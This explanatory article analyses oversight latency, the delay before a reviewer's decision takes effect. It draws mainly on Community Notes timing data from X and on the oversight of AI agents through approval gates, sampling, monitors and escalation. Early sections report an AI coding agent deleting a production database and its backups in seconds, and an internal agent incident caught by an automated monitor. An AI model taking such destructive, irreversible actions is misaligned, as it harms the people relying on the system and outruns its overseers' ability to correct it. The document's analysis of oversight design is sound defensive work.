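# Oversight latency: reviewing AI agents that act faster than people can agree

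## What review delay is and how its cost is measured

Review delay, or oversight latency, is the time from an action to the moment a reviewer's decision about it takes effect. The harm caused by the delay depends on how fast the action does its damage. A misleading post on the social network X, formerly Twitter, spreads for hours. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the views of about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet took 79.5 minutes to collect half of its first day's views. Removing a typical post after an hour would therefore still prevent more than half of its first-day views. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to carry out actions such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, can do its damage much faster. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses,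 in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A reviewer who took an hour to respond would have acted almost an hour after the database was gone.

Agents now take so many actions in sequence that people cannot approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that people make decisions at points chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Choosing those points well requires an estimate of how useful a late review still is.

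### Noticing, deciding, intervening

Review delay has three parts: the time to notice an action, the time to decide whether it was harmful, and the time to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses only two parts, monitoring and intervention, in which overseers gather evidence until they have enough to justify intervening. Deciding is worth timing separately because it is the part that grows when several people have to agree.

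The parts of a review delay can differ greatly in length. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the timings of an incident that OpenAI disclosed from its internal use of agents. An automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine tenths of the delay came after the person began reviewing, so a monitor twice as fast would have saved only seven or eight minutes out of almost three hours. The timings do not separate deliberation from the process of stopping the run.

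On social media, by contrast, a large part of the delay seems to come before anyone detects or flags an illegal post. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, infer this by comparing how long illegal posts stayed online with the much shorter times that platforms report between notification and removal. A legal deadline counted from the notification cannot shorten this earlier delay. Intervening takes time even when software does all the work. *AIR* (2026), which tests an automated system for containing and repairing incidents caused by agents, reports that checking took a small fraction of the agent's running time, while the response typically took about as long as the agent's own execution.

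Published delays also depend on the event they are measured from. Community Notes are short corrections that users of X write and rate, and a note becomes visible to everyone once it reaches "helpful" status. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) measures from the creation of a note to its first verdict, which excludes the time the post had already circulated. ISD, a nonprofit research group, measures from the post itself in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) and reports a median of more than 15 hours to a helpful note.

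Community Notes use consensus review, in which a verdict requires agreement among several people, often people who usually disagree. A jury works the same way, except that a court can compel jurors to attend and stay. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules on X. A note needs at least five ratings to be eligible for display, and the raters who find it helpful must represent different perspectives, which an algorithm infers from how they rated other notes. The note's status locks after two weeks. Only 11.5% of notes reach agreement on publication.

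Such rules lengthen the time to decide because a verdict isn't ready until the last required rater has responded, however quickly each person reads. In an invented example where a willing rater arrives every half hour on average, a single reviewer's verdict takes about half an hour, and a fifth rating arrives after about two and a half hours. If the verdict also needs two raters from a camp that supplies only one rater in ten, the wait for those two averages ten hours.

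Queues can also delay a lone reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that triggers 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 cases a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years, although the staff could presumably work faster in an emergency.

### Ways to arrange a review

Pre-action gating means checking an action before it runs, and blocking or holding it if it fails the check. A pharmacist does this with a prescription before handing over the medicine. For AI agents, the common form is the approval gate, which holds risky actions until a person reviews them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes this as the standard safety pattern. The gate delays the work and also takes up human attention, which Turan treats as a finite resource that each request uses up. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic, the developer of the Claude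 models, as reporting that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. As one remedy, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes tracing which planned steps depend on the held action and suspending only those, so the agent can continue with the rest.

Sampling means reviewing a chosen fraction of actions, usually after they have run. It takes little reviewer time and gives an estimate of how often things go wrong, but it will probably miss any given harmful action.

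Escalation passes only the doubtful or high-stakes cases to a slower, more capable reviewer, as when a cashier handles small refunds and calls the manager for a large one. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read only about 50 of them, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeping human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain.

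That rule depends on what counts as reversible. An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects with little effort or expense relative to the harm. For example, someone can restore a document from the recycle bin but can't undo sending it to a stranger. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration after an agent's action. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is responsible must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Deleting a posted message doesn't meet the last condition if people have read it, because they still know what it contained. A refund also falls short of restoration because it only compensates for the action and can leave a difference behind.

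An action can also stop being cleanly reversible while a reviewer deliberates. In file-editing tests, Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy after someone else had made later changes to the same file. This removed the other person's legitimate work along with the agent's edit. A more careful procedure, which merged the versions, kept edits in separate paragraphs but had to set overlapping ones aside. An action that could be undone cleanly after a minute may therefore take real work to undo after a day. *GoEX* (2024), a design for software that runs agents' actions, accepts review after the fact only if the actions can be undone or, failing that, the damage they can do is limited.

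### The half-life formula

The half-life of an action's effect is the time by which half of the eventual effect has happened; for a post, half of its views or reposts. Suppose that harm tapers off exponentially with half-life h. After one half-life, half of the harm is still to come, after two half-lives a quarter, and after a delay D the remaining share is 2^(−D/h). If the review then removes a fraction e of whatever is still to come, the share of the total harm that it prevents is

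e × 2^(−D/h)

If e = 0.5 and h = 2 hours, a review that arrives after one hour prevents about 35% of the harm. A review that arrives after 15 hours, or 7.5 half-lives, prevents 0.3%.

These inputs are illustrative but plausible. Pfeffer and colleagues put the mean half-life of a tweet's views at 131.6 minutes. For e, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a visible note cuts later reposts by 62% on average. Reposts in the same study had a half-life of about six hours, so a reviewer trying to limit reposts has more time than one trying to limit views.

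The formula puts a price on careful deliberation. Doubling e, from a review that halves the remaining harm to one that stops it entirely, is worth exactly one half-life of delay. With h at two hours, a panel that gets a perfect result but takes more than two hours longer than a mediocre single reviewer has lost the exchange, at least on this measure. (The panel may still be right to take its time if a wrong verdict would silence a truthful post.)

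Average delays can mislead. Suppose half of all reviews arrive after one hour and half after 29 hours. The mean delay is 15 hours, but the reviews together prevent about 18% of the harm, compared with 0.3% if they had all arrived at hour 15. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the fast half. For cases that never get a verdict and actions that a sampling scheme skips, the harm prevented is zero. A reviewer who looks at one action in a hundred therefore prevents, on average, a hundredth of what the formula gives.

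Real harm need not decay exponentially. Pfeffer and colleagues fitted two other curves to the views of tweets, one that levels off quickly and one that keeps rising slowly, following a logarithm. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) uses a power law, which drops quickly at first and then declines slowly over a long period. The table compares the exponential case with a simple power-law curve that has the same two-hour half-life, where the share of harm still to come is 1/(1 + D/h). Both columns use e = 0.5.

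| Delay D | Prevented, exponential decay | Prevented, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 35% | 33% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 25% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 13% |
| 15 hours | 0.3% | 6% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for quick reviews, but it changes the answer twentyfold for slow ones. The half-life alone is not enough to determine which column applies.

Schneider and Rizoiu also account for harmful posts provoking more harmful posts, which they modelled in Twitter discussions. Under the hashtag #climatescam, the typical half-life was only seven and a half minutes, yet their model gives a 29% reduction in harm from removal after 24 hours. An exponential curve with that half-life would make such late removal worthless. On their fitted curve, roughly 14% of a post's direct offspring are still to come after a day, and preventing those also prevents everything they would have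 provoked in turn. The same 24-hour rule achieved only 13% under #americafirst, even though the half-life was nearly twice as long, because each post provoked fewer others.

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) describes a less encouraging case. Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and those removals disrupted less than 1% of the engagement the researchers predicted for the posts.

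With agents, harm may even grow during the wait. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) points out that an agent left running can build later decisions on an unchecked assumption, so each further hour adds to what someone must eventually undo. A formula in which harm fades describes this badly, because the harm seems to grow more like a debt with interest.

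### When all the harm comes at once

An irreversible action can do all of its harm the moment it runs. Its half-life is then effectively zero, the remaining share is zero after any delay, and a review after the act prevents none of that harm, however fast the review or good the reviewer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the related legal point that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may fail against agents that act at superhuman speed or irreversibly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives ordinary examples of irreversible actions, such as emails to third parties and financial transactions, and argues that retrospective oversight alone will not be enough wherever irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

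A gate decides before the harm starts, so the delay term drops out. If the harmful actions are about equally bad, the gate prevents a share of the harm equal to one minus its miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions it lets through. The drawbacks of a gate are its false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the time that all other actions spend waiting.

Review after an irreversible act can still prevent a repetition. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent's request went through an interface that carried out deletions immediately and offered no undo. Railway later recovered the data, so the deletion was not strictly irreversible, but the OECD's entry still counts a 30-hour outage. Railway then changed the interface so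 that every deletion waits 48 hours before it becomes final, which protects customers if another agent makes a similar request.

When a harm can repeat, the review time should be compared with the time between occurrences. If a single agent makes a certain mistake once a month, its reviewers have weeks to find the cause before it happens again. With a thousand copies of that agent running at once, the same mistake happens about every 45 minutes, so about thirty more occur during a review that takes a day.

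## How long Community Notes take and what the delay costs

Community Notes started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for Twitter users in the United States. X publishes the notes, ratings and status changes, so researchers can time each step of the review, from the post to the moment a note appears under it.

### From draft to display

Community Notes contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). They start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. When a contributor drafts a note on a post, others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The note is labeled "needs more ratings" until there is a verdict.

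A plain vote could quickly decide whether to show a note. Birdwatch began with one, recommending a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", but an organised group could swing the result. The designers also wanted broader approval than a vote guarantees. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Keith Coleman of the product team describes Covid-19 as a good test, because notes on such a polarising topic had to seem helpful even to people who normally disagree.

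Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced the vote. A statistical model predicts how each contributor u will rate each note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first term, μ, is the general tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful. The rater term, i_u, is higher for generous raters. The viewpoint term multiplies a number for the rater's viewpoint (f_u) by one for the note's (f_n). Either can be positive or negative, so the product raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways. The model estimates both viewpoints from past ratings alone.

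The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain, and it alone is the note's score. In the 2022 version, a note got "helpful" status at 0.40 or above and "not helpful" at −0.08 or below. Notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

The model chooses all these numbers together so as to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large terms:

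Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

Agreement across viewpoints is necessary because the penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on viewpoints. In an invented example, raters in one camp have a viewpoint of +1 and raters in the other have −1. Everyone in the first camp rates a note helpful, which puts their ratings 0.7 above what μ and their rater terms predict. The model can split that 0.7 between the note term and the viewpoint term. The split with the lowest penalty puts five sixths into the viewpoint term and one sixth, about 0.12, into the note term. This is far below the 0.40 the note needs to appear, and more helpful ratings from the same camp barely raise it. If raters from the other camp also find the note helpful, the viewpoint term can't explain the ratings, because any value that raises the prediction for one camp lowers it for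 the other. Most of the 0.7 then goes into the note term, and the note appears.

The pilot ignored raters with fewer than ten ratings, then ran the model a second time without contributors whose early ratings had too often disagreed with the provisional verdicts. The second filter removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. A note that had received five ratings could therefore still have fewer than the five counted ratings it needed.

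### What agreement across viewpoints buys

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, surveyed 7,387 users in December 2021 to compare notes chosen by the new type of model with notes chosen by the 84% vote. People who saw a misleading tweet with a note chosen by the vote were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw it alone. People who saw it with a note chosen by the model were 41% less likely to agree. Republicans rated the model's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the vote's notes, and Democrats about three.

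A second survey, of 15,935 users in April 2022, found an effect of 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. It included some notes that scored too low for display, which may explain the smaller effect. Both surveys covered a few dozen notes.

Evidence on accuracy since then is mixed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite research that found notes about Covid-19 vaccines were typically of good quality. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), Wu, Fu and colleagues used language models to put health notes through a stricter test, which checked relevance, then correctness, then helpfulness. Only 73% of the notes that the crowd had rated helpful passed, and the researchers conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. Some of the failures, however, may be the models' own errors.

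The survey results allow a rough estimate of how long it is worth waiting for agreement. By the half-life formula, raising a note's effect on its readers from 22% to 41% justifies a little under one half-life of extra delay, or about two hours for a tweet's views. This estimate leaves out a large part of the designers' reasoning, which was that a wrong or partisan note could damage trust in all the others. Wojcik and colleagues write that they set the penalties high because they cared more about keeping poor notes off the site than about showing every good one.

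### Why most notes never get a verdict

Because of that caution, 88.5% of notes stay at "needs more ratings" permanently, according to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues. The share is similar for health notes. In *Better with Experience*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 48,295 of them up to October 2025 and found that 13.1% received any verdict and 10.1% were rated helpful.

One cause is a shortage of raters. In the pilot, the median note had four ratings, one short of the minimum. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reports in *A Deep Dive into X's Community Notes* (2025) that 8% of the English-language notes from 2024 had received no ratings, and that the share had passed 17% by early 2025. More people were writing notes, and the number of ratings didn't keep up. Some of the 2025 notes were only days old when the institute downloaded the data, so the true rise is probably smaller.

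The other cause is disagreement. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that on 69% of posts with several notes, the notes conflicted over whether the post was misleading. Some contributors write a note only to argue that the post doesn't need one, usually because they consider the post an opinion.

Among posts where at least one contributor had objected that no note was needed, 13.9% eventually showed a note, compared with 4.9% of the rest. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suggest that controversial posts draw more attention, which raises the chance that some note will pass. If that's right, a shortage of raters holds back more notes than open disagreement does, because disagreement also attracts raters.

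Agreement across viewpoints also takes longer because the first ratings tend to come from one audience. Wojcik and colleagues observed that contributors mostly rated notes they came across while using Twitter normally, so people who followed a tweet's author were much more likely to rate notes on it. Agreement also requires ratings from the other audience, who may not see the post until it has spread beyond its original circle. By then, it has already received many of its views.

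Many of the stuck notes in the 88.5% are wrong, redundant or attached to opinions, and a good reviewer would also have left them unpublished, so the figure doesn't measure how many good notes were missed. Still, it shows that an accurate note on a misleading post may never get a decision.

### Notes that appear and then vanish

The model reruns as ratings arrive, so a note can lose the status it has earned at any time before the two-week lock. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 437,396 notes written up to mid-2024. About 10% were displayed, and 30.2% of those later disappeared.

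Displaying a note publicly changes who rates it. The number of ratings rose by 39% when a note went public. The increase was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that stayed up. Contributors whose rating history resembled the note writer's began rating the note more favourably, while those with an opposing history became more hostile to it. The opposing group supplied only 8% of the ratings from four hours before display to four hours after. When Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without that group's ratings, scores rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for any others.

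Chuai and colleagues attribute this mostly to ideological or strategic rating, and point out that the opposing group marked down notes that cited high-quality sources. The rerun is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It shows that these ratings pulled the notes down, but the model is designed to take objections from the other side into account, so removing them tends to raise scores whether or not they were fair. Some notes would also fall back even if every rater were honest, because a note that crosses 0.40 on a handful of ratings has often done so partly by luck, and later ratings correct for that.

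Some accounts organise campaigns against notes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin shots. A note refuting it gained helpful status in only about three hours. The account behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other.

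Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by verified accounts with large followings, were the most likely to disappear. A correction would often matter most on those posts.

### What each published delay measures

Published figures for how long a note takes range from about six hours to two weeks, mostly because they cover different stages and different sets of notes.

Users notice misleading posts almost immediately. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find replies that dispute a post with reasons or evidence, and ran it on 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts with Community Notes. The median post got its first such reply within six minutes. The first note came at 9.7 hours. By then the typical post had about 15 disputing replies, though a few posts with far more raised the average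 to 70.

A single disputing reply would be a poor warning sign, because 79% of a small sample of posts with no note or note request also got at least one disputing reply within two hours. The number of disputing replies is more informative. Noted posts had a median of about 15, compared with four for the posts without notes at the same age.

After a note is written, it has to wait for raters. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues timed notes written between January 2023 and May 2025, and found a median of 6.2 hours from the writing of a note to helpful status, with a mean of 21.7 hours. From the original post to its first helpful note, the median was 15.3 hours and the mean 65.7. That median is close to the 15.9 hours you get by adding Zhang and colleagues' 9.7 hours of writing to the 6.2 hours of rating, although medians from different samples need not add up.

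For health notes, Wu and colleagues found a median of 10.4 hours from post to first note and another 7.2 hours from that note to its first verdict, whether helpful or not. Among the slowest tenth, however, rating took longer than writing, at more than 76 hours compared with more than 49. A note can wait for days if it doesn't get early ratings from both sides, and such notes pull the mean far above the median.

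With newer data, Fu and colleagues report a shorter writing stage for health notes, between 6.1 and 7.1 hours depending on whether the post contained images or video. Contributors may not have become quicker, because Fu and colleagues timed only the notes that eventually got a verdict, and notes written soon after the post are more likely to be rated helpful. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the later a note was written, the less likely it was to be rated helpful and the longer that rating took. The rating presumably takes longer because potential raters have moved on.

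DDIA reports that the average time from submission to publication fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, and Fortune (2025) repeated the 14 days as the time a note takes to go live. This figure is an outlier, probably because DDIA timed when a note's status locks rather than when the note first appears. Its report doesn't say so, but its summary describes the end point as publication "in a definite way", and a note's status locks after 14 days. If notes took that long to appear, the medians above would be impossible to explain.

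The 2022 figure supports this reading. When X introduced the lock in January 2023, it also applied it to older notes. A note written in September 2022 would have become final about four months later, no matter how soon readers first saw it. If this reading is right, much of the improvement from 100 days to 14 comes from a change in the rules.

| Source | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Post | First disputing reply | 0.1 hours (median) |
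| Zhang and colleagues | Post | First note written | 9.7 hours (median) |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Note written | Helpful status | 6.2 hours (median), 21.7 (mean) |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Post | First helpful note | 15.3 hours (median), 65.7 (mean) |
| Wu and colleagues, health | Post | First note written | 10.4 hours (median) |
| Wu and colleagues, health | First note written | First verdict | 7.2 hours (median) |
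| Fu and colleagues, health | Post | First note written, if it got a verdict | 6.1–7.1 hours (median) |
| Fu and colleagues, health | Note written | Verdict | 6.4–7.3 hours (median) |
| DDIA | Note written | Probably the status lock | 14 days (mean) |

The delay that matters for harm to readers runs from the post to the visible note, so 15.3 hours is the best single number for a note that succeeds. It excludes notes that never succeed and notes that appeared but then permanently lost their status. Professional fact-checkers are no faster. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite estimates that they take up to four days on average.

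Delays in writing notes and delays in rating them need different remedies. AI systems can now draft notes within minutes, but those drafts still have to wait for human raters unless the scoring changes too.

### What a late note still prevents

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what notes achieve. Slaughter and colleagues collected data on 40,078 posts from 2023. Nobody can observe how a noted post would have spread without its note, so they built a synthetic control for each one. They combined several posts without a visible note, weighting them so that the combination had spread in the same way as the noted post until the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference in spread after that point.

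Compared with the blend, reposts fell by 46.1% on average after a note appeared, but by only 11.6% over the whole life of the post.

The method depends on the blend continuing to behave as the noted post would have done without the note. If a news report debunked the claim at about the same time, the method would attribute both effects to the note. Wojcik and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment at Twitter that randomly showed or hid notes during normal use. Users who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the tweet. That is smaller than 46.1%, but it measures only the direct effect on each reader. Each prevented repost also prevents the reposts it would have led to, so the total effect across the network should be larger.

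Delay accounts for the difference between the 46.1% fall in reposts after a note and the 11.6% fall in all reposts. As in the half-life formula, the fall in all reposts is the fall after the note multiplied by the share of reposts still to come. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 gives a share of 25%, so on average three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note arrived.

Slaughter and colleagues also sorted the posts into four groups by how quickly the note appeared. The last column of the table shows each group's fall in total reposts divided by its fall in reposts after the note.

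| Speed of the note | Fall in all reposts | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest group | 24.9% | about 50% |
| Second | 12.3% | about 28% |
| Third | 4.3% | about 11% |
| Slowest group | 0.1% | about 2% |

The slowest notes had almost no effect on the spread of the posts they corrected. Even the fastest appeared after half of the reposts had already happened.

This comparison between groups shows only an association, because nobody assigned notes to be fast or slow. Posts that get quick notes probably differ from the others. They may be more obviously false, come from accounts that many contributors watch, or keep spreading for longer. Speeding up a note from the slowest group therefore wouldn't necessarily raise its effect from 0.1% to 24.9%. The upper limit on a note's effect is more certain, because a note can't undo reposts that have already happened. For the slowest group, that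 limit is around 2%.

These averages cover only posts on which a note became visible. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' counts imply that this happened on about 10.5% of the posts for which someone had proposed a note. If the rest got no benefit, the average fall in reposts across all posts with a proposed note would be around 1.2%. Popular posts probably get visible notes more often, so weighting by reposts would raise that figure, and many of the posts without a visible note didn't deserve one. Still, a typical proposed note prevents very little spread, mainly because it never appears.

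Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite evidence that people whose posts receive notes worry about their reputation and frequently retract the posts. Deleting a post stops all further reposts, which a note alone can't do. This is another argument for consensus, since a note that people on both sides endorse is presumably more embarrassing than one that only opponents like. But people usually delete a post in response to the note, so the reposts from the first fifteen hours or so remain.

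### Notes in crises

In a sample of claims about the 2024 hurricanes in the United States, only 10% had a note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. That is faster than the overall Community Notes average of 65.7 hours, but still too slow for a crisis, when people act within hours on what they read as they decide whether to leave home or where to ask for help.

The British riots of the same summer left even less time for a correction. On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. A false name for the attacker and the claim that he was an asylum seeker spread on X that day. Rioting began in the town the next evening and reached other towns and cities over the following week. A note that took the median 15.3 hours would have appeared before the first riot, but after most of the first day's readers had seen the claim. One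 that took 46 hours would have appeared after the riot. To prevent harm of this kind, a correction has to arrive before people go out into the street, so the half-life of a post's views is a poor guide to how quickly it is needed.

Meta began replacing professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of Community Notes in 2025. It then asked the Oversight Board, the body that reviews its moderation decisions, which countries to leave out when expanding the program. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from March 2026, concludes that delays and the small number of published notes "raise serious doubts" about how far notes can deal with harmful misinformation. It recommends against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict.

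The Oversight Board tells Meta to give more weight to harm that notes could create than to harm they fail to prevent, which includes harm from delay. In a conflict, armed groups could coordinate their ratings to get propaganda published, while people who have lost their internet connection can't rate notes. The scoring model also uses a single number for each viewpoint, so it can represent only one main division in a society. Where people are divided by ethnicity, religion and language as well as politics, the model might credit a note with agreement between opposing groups when those groups never disagreed on the matter, to the detriment of a minority.

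The Board did not test how well Meta's system works. Meta gave the Board some figures in confidence, including the average time to consensus in the United States, so outsiders can't compare that delay with X's.

Several fact-checking organisations asked the Board for a mixed system. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane" in which notes by certified fact-checkers would go up automatically, or their ratings would carry more weight. Automatic approval would remove the six or seven hours of rating, or days in the slowest cases. It would also bring back the distrust of fact-checkers that Birdwatch was designed to address. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side, and a reader who distrusts the source of a quick note may ignore it.

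## AI-written notes and the wait for human ratings

On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes. Anyone whose program passes an entry test can have it pick posts, draft notes and submit them through the AI Note Writer API. This speeds up the writing stage of the consensus process, but human volunteers still rate every note, and the same scoring algorithm still decides which ones appear.

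The half-life formula gives a rough upper limit on what faster writing can achieve. If writing took no time, a typical successful note would appear after the 6.2 hours of rating instead of after 15.9 hours. Reposts have a half-life of six hours, so 49% of them would still be to come when the note appeared, compared with 16% now. Views have a half-life of two hours, so the share still to come would rise from 0.4% to 12%.

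### How the AI writers work

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system they run at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. A new AI writer starts with practice notes that raters don't see. It qualifies once its latest 50 pass automatic checks for working links, abuse, and resemblance to notes that people have found helpful. Of the 65 accounts that started this test, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

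After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes that got a verdict, the quota drops to two a day. Human writers average a hit rate of about 1.4% on comparable notes. An AI writer with that rate would be allowed about five notes a day.

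People can write a note on any post, but AI writers have to choose posts from four feeds that users have questioned. A post can enter the largest feed after a single indirect sign of doubt, such as someone asking Grok, X's AI assistant, whether the post is true. It moves into the smaller feeds as users explicitly request a note.

| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post | Share of posts with a helpful human note that the feed covers |
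|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 604 minutes | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73% |

Waiting for more requests gives a better selection of posts but leaves less time for a note to do some good. The median post in the smallest feed is 604 minutes (about 10.1 hours) old, whereas the median post used to get its first human note at 9.7 hours. In the largest feed, a tenth of the posts arrive within nine minutes.

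Drafting adds very little to this delay. An experimental AI writer that Fu and colleagues built for health notes took just under two minutes per note, including web searches. For an AI writer, almost all of the writing stage is therefore the wait for users to notice the post.

Most AI notes come from one program, the Community Writer, which Miller's team built and which uses the same public interface as other people's programs. A first model estimates each post's chance of getting a helpful note and drops the posts with the lowest chances. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts and either draft notes or decline. Other models then look for reasons to reject the drafts, for example by comparing the images in a post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed held about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes on 77,000 of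 them and submitted notes on 9,000, and its notes on 946 reached helpful status.

The program also fetches new ratings every 60 seconds and can delete one of its own notes after only three ratings if the note is very unlikely to succeed. Raters then stop seeing it. Deleted notes still count against the quota, so a writer can't flood raters with drafts and delete the bad ones later.

### More notes, and earlier ones

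In those four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while its notes received 22% of contributors' ratings. On posts where it and another writer both had a note, its note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it had deleted.

Daily helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and 42% of the posts with a helpful note had no human proposal. But their figures suggest that AI notes also replaced some human ones. For every 100 helpful notes before the launch, there were 186 in September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, as it did in June, everyone else produced about 89. That number includes notes by other AI writers, so helpful notes by people would have fallen by at least 11%. Perhaps some contributors see an AI note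 on a post and don't bother to write their own. The estimate is rough because it applies June shares to September growth, but even a somewhat larger fall would leave most of the increase intact.

### Why the verdict takes as long as before

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 analysis by the US think tank R Street Institute, timed the next stage using public data from September 2025 to March 2026. The median time from submission to first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). About a quarter of verdicts in each group took longer than 15 hours.

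A smaller study, Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), seems to contradict the claim that AI writes first. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025. On the 814 posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. X released a post to the AI writer only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write as soon as they saw it. The AI notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. The AI notes that reached helpful status took 7.4 hours to do so, compared with 5.9 for human notes, though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

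Most of that disadvantage seems to come from the AI notes arriving late. When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the AI notes had nearly as many ratings as the human ones (54 and 57). Their median time to helpful status was 4.6 hours, against 5.5 for the human notes. The difference could easily be chance, since only 41 and 49 notes were successful, but there is no sign that raters need longer to judge AI notes.

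The three results are compatible. Miller and colleagues report which note arrived first for a program that could use the largest and fastest feed. Li and Bakker also compared arrival order, but their writer had to wait for more flags. R Street measures time only from when a note exists, so its results don't include any time saved before that. If an AI submits a note three hours before a person would have, readers should see it about three hours sooner, after the same six-hour wait for ratings.

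R Street's data end before the largest increase in AI note writing. AI wrote 12.7% of notes in March 2026, and by June the Community Writer alone wrote 41%. R Street left open whether verdicts would stay as quick once AI's share of notes approached 20%.

### Ratings as the scarce resource

In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to be rated helpful, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes stuck without a verdict had fewer than that. Every additional note needs ratings from the same volunteers. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) counted about 757,000 notes calling a post misleading in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Those notes averaged 50 ratings each, compared with 84 for the 2025 notes. By these figures, the number of notes per month rose by about half, while the total ratings they received per month fell by about 9%. That fall may disappear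 because the newest notes were still collecting ratings, but the supply of ratings has not kept up with the supply of notes.

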